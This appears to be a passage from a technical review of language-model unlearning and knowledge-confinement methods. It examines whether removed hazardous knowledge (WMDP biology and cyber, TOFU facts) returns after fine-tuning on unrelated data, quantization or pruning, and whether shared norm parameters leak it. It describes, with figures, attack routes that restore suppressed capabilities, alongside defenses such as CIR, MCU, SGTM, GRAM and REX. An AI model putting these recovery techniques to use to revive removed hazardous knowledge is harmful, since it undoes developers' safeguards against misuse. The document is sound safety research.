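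A low recovery rate doesn't prove that a fact is gone. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, training on a subset T of the facts might recover only that subset. High recovery can also mislead in less careful tests. Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, found that some evaluations add substantial new information to the model. *Probing Knowledge Recovery in Unlearned Models* judged only 40 to 47 percent of recovered answers to WMDP questions to be genuine. The rest had contradictory reasoning or were degenerate text.

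### A shared block

Since T contains no answers to V, training on T probably lifts a general block on answering. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) call this block an inhibitor and try to replace it with several separate ones. Their method first unlearns set A while training the model to keep set B, then unlearns both. The first stage has to create a block that affects only A, so later training on B shouldn't remove it.

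In a toy classification task, ordinary unlearning reduced accuracy on A to 2 percent, and retraining on B raised it to 93 percent. After layered unlearning, the same retraining raised it to only 30 percent. Retraining on A still restored accuracy on B to 96 percent, so the protection worked in only one direction. RMU showed similar one-way protection in a 7-billion-parameter language model, but the protection was weaker when the attacker trained on ordinary text instead of multiple-choice questions.

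The team also swapped parts between ordinary and layered versions of a one-layer transformer with 4,288 parameters. The attention parts were essential for resisting relearning. Researchers could try the same kind of swap in a larger model to test whether norm gains help block relearning.

### Recovery without any forgotten data

Sometimes an attacker can restore removed knowledge without using any of the forgotten examples. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained a small image classifier, then used several methods to unlearn 500 unusual pictures of airplanes. Accuracy on those pictures fell to about 50 percent, roughly what a model trained without them achieves. They then fine-tuned the unlearned models on the retain set, which contained none of the 500 pictures. For several methods, accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100 percent.

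The control model, trained from scratch without those pictures, stayed at about 50 percent after the same fine-tuning, so the retain set alone can't explain the recovery. The unlearned models must have kept information about the airplanes.

The methods most vulnerable to this attack had barely changed the weights. Siddiqui and colleagues measured the straight-line distance between the original and unlearned weights and found that methods that moved the weights farther generally resisted the attack better. One of their own methods adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then fine-tunes on the retain set. After one pass of fine-tuning, accuracy on the forgotten images was 43.5 percent, and the attack raised it only to 61.1 percent. The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new images.

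This distance adds up squared changes over all parameters, so the few norm gains barely affect it. A large distance therefore doesn't show that the gains changed. In the image classifier, noise of 0.02 could overwhelm a typical weight but would change a gain of 1 by only about 2 percent. If the gains were near 1, they barely changed and still didn't preserve the classifier's knowledge of airplanes. This is only weak, indirect evidence about language models, and Siddiqui and colleagues left which layers matter to future work.

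Training on harmless data can also restore knowledge removed from a language model. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) unlearned ten of TOFU's invented authors in Llama 2 7B, then tried to recover their full names through further training. One set of training questions asked for other facts about the same authors, such as where they were born. Another asked for the full names of different authors, using the same wording as the questions about the missing names. After 50 unlearning steps of gradient ascent, training on the first set never restored the missing names, while training on the second restored them within a few updates.

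When Yoon and colleagues gave every dataset the same number of training updates and counted each run's best result, related topics largely lost their advantage in bringing back removed knowledge. Earlier work had concluded that a shared topic mattered most, but they found that those experiments had given different datasets different numbers of updates. On a Harry Potter benchmark, even meaningless filler text brought back about as much as text about the characters.

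One likely reason removed knowledge returns is that unlearning suppresses the form of an answer along with its content. If a model learns not to complete "The author's full name is", training it to complete the phrase for other authors can undo that. Paraphrasing the forget set into many forms before unlearning reduced this recovery.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, studied how much damage a model can recover from. They used gradient ascent to carry out 100 successive removal requests on a 6-billion-parameter model. With a learning rate of 0.000005, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9 to 9.1 percent, and brief fine-tuning brought it back to 80.0. With a rate six times higher, accuracy fell to 0 and recovered only to 2.1 percent.

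At the higher rate, accuracy on the retain set also fell to 0, so the forgetting lasted because unlearning had ruined the whole model. In the reversible cases, the model's internal features had largely kept their structure. These relearning tests are less strict than Deeb and Roger's because some of them retrained the model on the forget set itself, but they confirm that a very low score isn't evidence of erasure.

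### Recovery by rounding

Developers often quantize models, storing weights with fewer bits to save memory. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that quantizing an unlearned model to 4 bits per weight brought back much of the removed knowledge. *Reversing Unlearning with Compression Techniques*, a project from an AI safety training program, repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and TOFU. It also tried pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero.

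The table shows the average probability of the correct answer to a forget-set question. It was 0.992 before unlearning, and 0.104 in a model that was never trained on the forgotten authors.

| Method | Unlearned | 8-bit | 4-bit | 10% pruned | 20% pruned | 30% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.028 | 0.033 | 0.672 | 0.187 | 0.979 | 0.938 |
| SimNPO | 0.088 | 0.096 | 0.210 | 0.112 | 0.333 | 0.935 |
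| RMU | 0.067 | 0.083 | 0.649 | 0.124 | 0.963 | 0.940 |

Compression involves no training, so the model can't have learned anything about the authors from it. Before compression, all three methods had pushed the probability of the answers below that of a model with no knowledge of the authors, which suggests that they suppressed the answers instead of removing what the model knew.

The usual explanation is that unlearning changes weights too little for the changes to survive rounding. Gradient difference changed weights by about 0.000025 on average. If a 4-bit format allows 16 evenly spaced values from −0.05 to 0.05, neighboring values are 0.0067 apart. A change of 0.000025 would then move only about one weight in 270 to a different value, and the rest would round to the same values as before unlearning. SimNPO made changes about twice as large, and its unlearning survived rounding better.

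This explanation may be incomplete. The few weights that cross a rounding boundary move by a full rounding step, so the average change over many weights could stay about the same. Rounding also introduces errors much larger than the changes from unlearning, and these may disrupt the suppression. RMU made even smaller changes than gradient difference, but slightly less knowledge returned at 4 bits, so the size of the changes isn't the only factor.

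Pruning reverses unlearning partly because the largest changes are concentrated in small weights. In the MLP output matrices, 76 percent of the weights that the unlearning method gradient difference changed most were among the smallest 10 percent. Pruning sets these small weights to zero, which erases the changes.

Pruning changed only the weights of linear layers, and the quantization software normally converts only those weights. The norm gains therefore kept their post-unlearning values while the knowledge came back. Recovery evidently doesn't require changing the gains, though they may still have helped preserve the knowledge.

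The project was its author's first in AI safety, and the write-up lists 450 authors in TOFU instead of 200, but the main result agrees with the original study. That result may not extend to every kind of model, since Siddiqui and colleagues found that quantization didn't reverse unlearning in their image classifiers.

### Changes along dominant directions

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked for a common cause in the model's internal vectors. They recorded the MLP outputs in all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B on the WMDP-Cyber forget set and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first few directions, called dominant components, accounted for most of the variation, while each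 of the thousands of minor components after them accounted for very little.

To see where unlearning acts, the team calculated each component's share of the total change:

$$\text{change ratio}_k=\frac{|\langle h_u-h_o,v_k\rangle|}{\sum_j|\langle h_u-h_o,v_j\rangle|}$$

Here v_k is the direction of component k, h_o is the original vector, h_u is the vector after unlearning, and the angle brackets measure how far a change goes along a direction. A second ratio shows how much of the change relearning reverses, with h_r as the vector after relearning:

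$$\text{recovery ratio}_k=\frac{\langle h_u-h_r,v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u-h_o,v_k\rangle}$$

Suppose unlearning lowers a vector's value along one component from 10 to 4, and relearning raises it to 9.4. The recovery ratio is 5.4 divided by 6, or 0.9. If the value along another component falls from 1 to 0.4 and recovers only to 0.5, its ratio is about 0.17.

Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mainly changed the dominant components, and that those changes were also the easiest to reverse, with recovery ratios often above 0.9. Minor components changed less and recovered less. The pattern held for gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and other methods, and for forget sets of different sizes.

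They offer two theorems to explain it. In the first, the expected squared change along a component is roughly proportional to that component's variance. How unlearning changes a vector depends on the vector itself, so the changes differ most along the directions in which the vectors already differ most. As a result, unlearning mostly changes features that many texts share.

The second theorem states that after T_r steps of relearning,

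$$\text{recovery ratio}_k\approx 1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r}$$

where σ_k² is the component's variance and c is a constant. For example, if 100 steps restore 95 percent of the change along one component, they restore only 3 percent along a component with a hundredth of the variance. To restore 95 percent there, the attacker would need 10,000 steps. Xiao and colleagues add that more steps may not help, because minor components carry details specific to individual examples. Training on other examples pushes those details in inconsistent directions, and the pushes average out.

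Both theorems depend on strong approximations. They assume that the model responds almost linearly to weight changes, as in the kernel argument for counting parameters, and that a weight update affects all directions about equally. The second theorem also assumes that the attacker's data has the same dominant components as the forget set. Its proof mostly asserts the exponential form rather than deriving it, so the measurements are stronger evidence than the theorem.

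### CIR: leaving common features alone

The most durable result of this new method depends on an earlier one, by Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. They found that making a model unlearn that the capital of France is Paris also pushed it to forget that Madrid is the capital of Spain, 84 percent as strongly. Making "Paris" less likely can disrupt how the model processes the word "capital" or the sentence form, and the model also needs both to recall that Madrid is Spain's capital.

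When unlearning damages general features, an attacker's training data probably uses those features and therefore repairs them. In 50 unlearning runs, Sondej and Yang found that relearning undid only the forgetting that had occurred after the loss on the retain set rose by more than 0.1 percent. They chose this threshold by trial and error, but the result suggests that damage to general abilities makes unlearning reversible.

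CIR filters these features out of each update. For one token, the ordinary change to a matrix is the product of its input vector a and the gradient g at its output. CIR first finds the most common directions in each, including the average direction, and removes them:

$$\Delta W=-\eta\,(P_g\,g)(P_a\,a)^{T}$$

P_a and P_g remove the common directions, and η is the learning rate. Sondej and Yang removed the average direction and 24 principal components from the inputs, and the average direction and 36 principal components from the gradients. They edited only MLP matrices and recalculated the components after every pass through the forget set.

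They also introduced a loss called MLP Breaking, which pushes each MLP's output until it is at right angles to the original. On WMDP-Cyber, accuracy after relearning was 57.2 percent with an existing method called Circuit Breakers. Adding CIR lowered it to 43.7 percent, and replacing the loss with MLP Breaking lowered it to 37.4 percent.

CIR is based on the assumption that the features to remove are rare. This assumption makes sense for a specific fact, but Sondej and Yang warn that it may fail for tendencies such as deceptiveness or power-seeking, whose features may appear in many texts. CIR could then protect the features a developer wants to remove.

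### Aiming at minor components

Xiao and colleagues take the same idea into the loss function. Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components from a vector before calculating the loss:

$$P_\perp(h)=h-\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\langle h,v_k\rangle v_k$$

Here v₀ is the direction of the average vector and the other v_k are the top K − 1 principal components. Suppose an MLP's original output is (10, 1), with the first coordinate along a dominant component. MLP Breaking trains the model to reduce the dot product of the current and original outputs. This starts at 101, with 100 coming from the first coordinate, so training will mostly change that coordinate. MCU removes the first coordinate from the original output, leaving (0, 1), so only the second coordinate affects the loss.

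The team tested MCU on WMDP-Cyber with Deeb and Roger's split into T and V. Scores are percentages, and guessing would give 25.

| Method | MMLU | Cyber accuracy after unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 57.6 | – |
| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU + MCU | 49.3 | 28.8 | 53.9 |
| RMU + CIR | 64.1 | 28.0 | 50.5 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 31.7 | 43.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
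| MLP Breaking + MCU | 60.4 | 26.0 | 52.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 65.3 | 26.2 | 28.5 |

RMU alone appeared to remove nearly all the knowledge, but relearning restored almost all of it, and adding MCU barely helped. CIR resisted relearning much better, especially with MLP Breaking. Adding MCU then lowered accuracy after relearning from 37.2 to 31.6 percent.

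SAM, a training method that looks for solutions less sensitive to small weight changes, did better on this test, reaching 28.5 when the team used it in place of MCU. MCU did better than SAM on biology questions (26.4 percent compared with 31.4 percent) and historical dates (30.9 percent compared with 36.9 percent).

The choice of directions seems to matter. With MLP Breaking and CIR, removing 32 dominant directions from the loss led to 31.6 percent accuracy after relearning, compared with 36.9 percent for 32 less important components and 37.6 percent for 32 random directions. Removing random directions was about the same as not using MCU. MCU also kept its advantage among models with nearly equal accuracy before relearning.

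These differences come from few questions. The cyber forget set has 203, and V is a fifth of it, so a gap of 5.6 points is about two questions. Results on three datasets and two other model families mostly agree, which makes the overall pattern more convincing than any single comparison.

### Are dominant directions outlier dimensions?

These results suggest that targeting the model's most prominent features, including outlier dimensions, could be the wrong way to fix an incomplete removal. Ordinary unlearning already changes a few dominant directions, and those changes are both the most disruptive and the easiest to reverse.

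But principal components differ from outlier dimensions. A principal component can combine all 4,096 coordinates rather than being a single one, and its dominance depends on how much the vectors vary along it, not on how large their values are.

An outlier dimension can overlap with the first principal component when its values vary a lot. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 100, the other 4,095 have a standard deviation of 1, and all are independent, the outlier accounts for 71 percent of the total variance and the first principal component points almost exactly along it. A massive activation that appears only on the first token could have this effect.

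An outlier that always has the same value adds nothing to the variance, but it does affect the average vector. If one coordinate averages 200 and the others average 1, the average direction nearly coincides with the outlier coordinate (cosine 0.95). MCU and CIR both remove the average direction, so they would largely leave such an outlier alone.

Norm gains can change which directions are dominant. Xiao and colleagues analyzed MLP outputs before the next norm layer, where an outlier can still be large. CIR analyzes the inputs to matrices, and the first matrices in each MLP receive vectors that the gains have already rescaled. In the earlier example, a gain of 0.004 reduced a normalized outlier from 61 to 0.24. That coordinate could dominate the residual stream without being prominent in CIR's analysis. Neither study checked whether its principal components matched particular coordinates,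 so their overlap with outlier dimensions is an inference.

### The average direction and biases

The average direction may be linked to biases, because adding a constant to every token's vector shifts the average without changing how the vectors vary around it. If unlearning mainly shifted the average, a bias or a single added vector might be enough to shift it back. This is also an inference, since neither team trained biases.

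The evidence that the average matters is mixed. Xiao and colleagues compared versions of MCU that did and didn't treat the average direction separately, again with MLP Breaking and CIR:

| Version | Cyber accuracy after relearning | Biology accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Without MCU | 37.2 | 29.7 |
| MCU without the average direction | 31.7 | 35.4 |
| Full MCU | 31.6 | 26.4 |

Leaving out the average direction made MCU worse than no MCU on biology questions, but barely changed the final accuracy on cyber questions. Sondej and Yang also found that CIR performed poorly when it removed only the average. A shift in the average may therefore explain some recovery, but probably not most of it.

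Even a strong result wouldn't have shown that biases store the knowledge, because MCU removes each vector's component along the average direction, and that component, unlike a bias, can vary from token to token.

### The missing test

None of these studies tests relearning through norm gains or biases alone, or compares relearning with and without them, so they don't show directly whether these small components can bring removed knowledge back.

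Several experiments show that recovery doesn't need large changes to the gains. Pruning didn't change them, and low-rank adapters, which LACUNA's attack used, normally don't either. Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern of change and recovery with low-rank adapters of rank 8 to 64, though they don't state which layers had adapters.

The gains could hardly change in Deeb and Roger's test either. Their optimizer, Lion, moves each parameter by about the learning rate at every step, and the highest rate they tried was 0.0000032. Six passes over 628 questions take at most 3,768 steps, so a parameter could move by no more than about 0.012, which is around 1 percent of a gain of 1 but 60 percent of a weight of 0.02. Changes to the matrices therefore probably brought back most of the knowledge, although a very small gain on an outlier dimension could still have changed considerably.

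A direct test could retrain the same unlearned model on T in three ways, changing only the gains, everything except the gains, or as many randomly chosen weights as there are gains. The gains would need a higher learning rate than the matrices, or the test would mainly measure how slowly they change. As a control, a model that never learned the facts would need the same retraining. If training only the gains brought back V, it would show that changing the gains can unblock the answers, but not that the gains had stored those answers.

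## Do methods that confine knowledge during training leave the norms open?

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge that has already spread through a model. Another approach controls where the knowledge can go during training, then deletes that part of the model. A leading version apparently lets text about the unwanted subject change the norms, which remain after the deletion. Yet the resulting model relearns the subject about as slowly as models trained without that text, so little knowledge seems to leak through the norms. Nobody appears to have repeated such a run where the only change was to stop that text from updating the norms.

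### Gradient routing

Ordinary training lets every example change every parameter. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, limit this by weighting the gradient as it flows backward through the network:

$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v}=\sum_u \alpha_{(v,u)}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

Here v is a value inside the network, each u is a value computed directly from it, and α is a weight that the developer sets for each connection and training example. Setting α to 1 everywhere gives ordinary training, and setting it to 0 for a connection blocks learning along that connection. The forward pass doesn't change, so the whole network still helps to predict every example.

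To remove knowledge, the team adds new units to some layers and trains the model from scratch. On chosen tokens from the forget set, they lower the learning rate of the original units in those layers, sometimes below zero. They then delete the new units and fine-tune briefly on the retain set to repair the damage.

In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, they instead routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 existing MLP units in each of the first eight layers. They deleted those units, repaired the model, and retrained it on two of WMDP's biology texts. After retraining, its loss was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion on other biology texts, and 0.032 higher on general web text. Leaving the 20 tokens out of the calculation barely changed the increase on biology texts, so the units had held information about more than those tokens.

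Once some units specialize in a subject, they also help predict related unlabeled text, which leaves less for the rest of the model to learn. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption.

This kind of mask still leaves parts of the model open to change. Suppose a unit computes h = w₁x and the next step computes y = w₂h. Blocking the gradient at h stops updates to w₁, but the gradient for w₂ is the error at y times h. That gradient doesn't pass through the block, so the forget text can still change w₂. It can also change the norm layer before the unit, through gradients from the unmasked units.

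### Selective gradient masking and its parameter split

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) close the gap at w₂ with selective gradient masking (SGTM), which masks the gradients of the parameters themselves. They tested it on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, aiming to remove the model's knowledge of biology.

In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units for biology. Training then treated three kinds of text differently:

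- For articles labeled as biology, the software ran the whole model and computed every gradient, then set the gradients of the retained part to zero before updating.
- For a random tenth of the other articles, it set the reserved part to zero during the forward pass, so the rest of the model learned to work alone.
- The remaining articles trained the whole model normally.

After training, the team deleted the reserved part by setting it to zero.

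In the split given in an appendix, the biases of the first MLP matrix are divided along with the hidden units, since each unit has one. The output biases of the MLP and attention blocks count as retained because they add to the whole residual stream and don't belong to any unit or head. A footnote places the norm parameters in a shared group that all text can update and that remains after deletion, but another appendix describes this group as empty by default. The footnote is probably more reliable because it deals specifically with norms, but confirming this would require checking the training code.

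| Part of the model | Parameters | Can labeled biology text change it? | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved heads and MLP units | 4.2 million | yes | deleted |
| Other heads and MLP units | 197.2 million | no | kept |
| Attention and MLP output biases | 32,768 | no | kept |
| Embeddings | 52.5 million | no | kept |
| Norm gains and biases | 67,584 | yes, according to the footnote | kept |

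These counts follow from the model's dimensions. They match the published total of 254.054 million if the model has 33 LayerNorm layers with gains and biases, plus one output bias per vocabulary token.

### What could pass through a shared norm?

Biology text can change the retained weights indirectly through a shared gain. In this model, raising one gain in front of an MLP from 1 to 1.1 would have the same effect as strengthening 4,032 retained weights by 10 percent. The gains also have time to move, since training lasted 9,689 steps with a peak learning rate of 0.006, far more than in a typical unlearning run.

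However, a gain changes all those weights in the same proportion. It could strengthen a feature that biology shares with other subjects, such as a response to technical terms, but it couldn't connect a particular enzyme to its function unless the surviving units already did. A bias in the final norm could make biology words more likely everywhere, but it couldn't determine which one fits a given context. At 2 bits per parameter, all the norm parameters together could hold about 17 kilobytes, while the biology articles contain about 137 million tokens.

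A gain could matter more if a single coordinate carried a whole concept, because that one gain could then turn the concept up or down. Cloud and colleagues trained such a model by routing the token "California" to one coordinate of the residual stream in the middle layers. Related words such as "Sacramento" ended up there too, and adding a number to that coordinate made the model write about California. In ordinary models, concepts rarely line up this neatly with single coordinates.

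SGTM also leaves a much larger route than the norms for biology knowledge to reach the retained parameters. Nine tenths of the articles without a biology label train the whole model normally, and many of them, such as those on medicine, contain some biology. Any biology knowledge that remains after the deletion may therefore be in the retained matrices.

### How long does biology take to relearn?

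Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of each model on an equal mix of biology and other text. They measured how much biology text each model needed to match the biology loss of a model trained normally on all the data. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another without the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
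|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

Labeled biology articles never affected the norms of the filtered models, but they could change SGTM's norms throughout training. If SGTM's norms had retained much biology knowledge after the deletion, it should have relearned biology faster than the filtered models. It didn't, which is good evidence that the norms didn't retain much. The comparison with RMU provides less evidence about norms, because RMU changed only a few MLP layers in a model where every part had already learned from biology text.

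SGTM's model was slightly worse on general text, which alone might have slowed its relearning and hidden a smaller leak. To check this, the team restarted the filtered models from earlier checkpoints with the same general loss as SGTM's. SGTM then took about as long to relearn biology as the model filtered only for biology. But its biology loss fell faster at first, and the team suggests that the deletion had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

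Another of their experiments puts a rough limit on the leak. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removed Spanish. Even when a fifth of the Spanish text had no label, the model's final loss on Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, compared with 718 million in the full training set. The little Spanish ability that remained includes anything that passed through the norms, the unlabeled text and the embeddings, which were also shared in this experiment.

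The true leak may be larger than measured, because deleting parameters can make the model assign very low probabilities to Spanish words, which raises the loss even if the model still has useful knowledge. The team corrected for this in its main results but not in this measurement.

### Sharing more of the model

Versions of SGTM that open other parts of the model are the closest thing to a test of sharing. Shilov and colleagues compare them by converting each biology loss into a compute penalty. A penalty of 99 percent means that an ordinary model would reach the same loss with 1 percent of its normal training compute.

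After the deletion, the standard version had a penalty of 99 percent, meaning that its remaining biology knowledge matched that of a model trained normally with 1 percent of the compute. Sharing the embeddings and the MLP output matrices, which hold about 47 percent of the model's parameters, lowered the penalty to 88 percent, equivalent to 12 percent of the compute. But the sharing version also reserved 256 MLP units per layer instead of 64 and changed how much text the model trained on without the reserved part, so sharing may not explain the whole difference.

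A second comparison, with the other settings unchanged, shared the output matrices and biases of both the attention and MLP blocks. At any given level of general performance, this removed less biology knowledge than standard SGTM or either kind of filtering. The output biases are small components, but they were shared only together with about 84 million matrix weights.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, varied the amount of sharing more systematically. Their method, GRAM, adds a small removable MLP module for each restricted subject. The rest of the model, including the norms, is a shared core. Text on a restricted subject always updates that subject's module, and updates the core with a probability the developer chooses.

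One experiment varied the probability of letting restricted text into the core from 0 to 1, using a small model trained on children's stories. Each model's score was the fraction of normal training that an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. At a probability of 0, the model scored 0.69 on the removed topics, and fine-tuning on a sample of those topics raised this to 0.78. At a probability of 1, it scored 0.89 before fine-tuning and 0.97 after. Letting restricted text into the core therefore weakens the removal, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the norms, because it opens and closes them to that text along with everything else in the core.

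Their 800-million-parameter model, trained on subjects such as virology and nuclear physics, used a probability of 0.5, so roughly half the virology batches could change the norms. After the team removed the modules, the model still performed about as poorly on the restricted subjects as models trained on filtered data, and it resisted fine-tuning about as well. This agrees with SGTM's results in a larger model.

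### Confined knowledge can still be hard to remove

Preventing the confined data from updating any shared parameter wouldn't guarantee a clean deletion. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained a 344-million-parameter model on 20,000 children's stories that appeared once and 100 that appeared 128 times. In the MLPs, the repeated stories could update only a set of memorization units, and the other stories only the remaining units.

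The model learned general language more slowly than an ordinary model. Deleting the memorization units also made it worse on new stories, and the damage grew as training went on. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to co-adaptation. The memorization units are active on every story, so the other units learn to adjust to their output. Suppose the correct output for an ordinary story is 5 and the memorization units contribute 2. The other units then learn to contribute 3, so deleting the memorization units lowers the output from 5 to 3.

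The interference occurs through the forward pass, so it can happen even when the two kinds of text update separate parameters. The team proves this for a simple linear network. In the full experiment, they masked gradients only in the MLPs, so training on any story could still update the attention, embeddings and norms, which may also have contributed to the interference.

GRAM shows a similar effect. When every batch of general text also activated a random module, the core came to depend on the modules, and its score on general text fell to 0.79 after they were removed, compared with 0.98 when general text had never activated them. SGTM guards against this dependence by training on some text with the reserved part switched off.

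Ghosal and colleagues' own method activates a different subset of memorization units for each story and lets every story update the shared units. Each memorization unit is then active less often, so the rest of the model can't rely on it. After they deleted these units, the model did about as well on new stories as an ordinary model. Its loss on the repeated stories rose to about 66 percent of the loss of a model that had never memorized them, so some memorization remained. They didn't test whether further training could bring back the memorization that had been removed.

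### Frozen norms and removable experts

Confining knowledge from the start requires training a new model. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead start with an already trained mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many alternative MLPs, called experts. Their method, REX, released that October, moves hazardous knowledge into experts that a developer can delete.

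In each layer, REX copies the eight experts that hazardous text uses most relative to general text, then scales down the originals. During the next stage of training, hazardous text can update only the copies and general text only the originals, while both can update the router. Extra loss terms train the router to send hazardous text to the copies. In the run that removed biology from Qwen3.5, the team kept even the copies fixed, so all the knowledge in the copies came from the original experts.

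REX freezes the norms, attention and embeddings at this stage. Training on hazardous text therefore can't change the norms, whereas it could change SGTM's shared norms. But REX's norms had already been trained on all the pretraining text, and freezing them preserves whatever they learned. Jin and colleagues note that the attention matrices and other parts they froze can retain hazardous knowledge, and the same reasoning applies to the norms. In a model trained from scratch, a developer could avoid both problems by masking the norms' gradients on hazardous text, as SGTM does for output biases.

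After deleting the copies, the team applied RMU to MLPs in three early layers to clean up the remaining model, again with the norms frozen. They then fine-tuned it on 250 million tokens of general instructions that excluded the life sciences. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing gives 25 percent.

| Model | Original | Copies deleted | After cleanup | Fine-tuned after cleanup | Fine-tuned with copies, then deleted |
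|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2 | 62.9 | 32.4 | 63.0 | 42.8 |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 64.3 | 29.6 | 64.6 | 55.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9 | 70.2 | 33.6 | 55.7 | 41.3 |

Deleting the copies alone left most of the knowledge in place. The cleanup hid much of what remained, but in Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, fine-tuning returned accuracy almost exactly to its level before the cleanup. REX still did better than RMU alone, under which accuracy in Qwen3.5 rose from 44.1 to 78.3 percent after the same fine-tuning.

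The last column shows the results of putting the copies back after the cleanup, fine-tuning the whole model, and deleting the copies again. The copies absorb much of what the model relearns during fine-tuning. A developer can do this before releasing a model, but someone who downloads the public version doesn't have the copies, so the second-to-last column is a better guide to what their fine-tuning would do.

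The norms were trainable again during this fine-tuning, but with about 500 steps and a peak learning rate of 0.000002, each gain could change by only about 0.001. Changes this small probably explain little of Qwen3.5's rise from 32.4 to 63.0 percent. The experiment doesn't show how much the norms' existing values helped, because the original experts, attention matrices and embeddings also stayed in the model.
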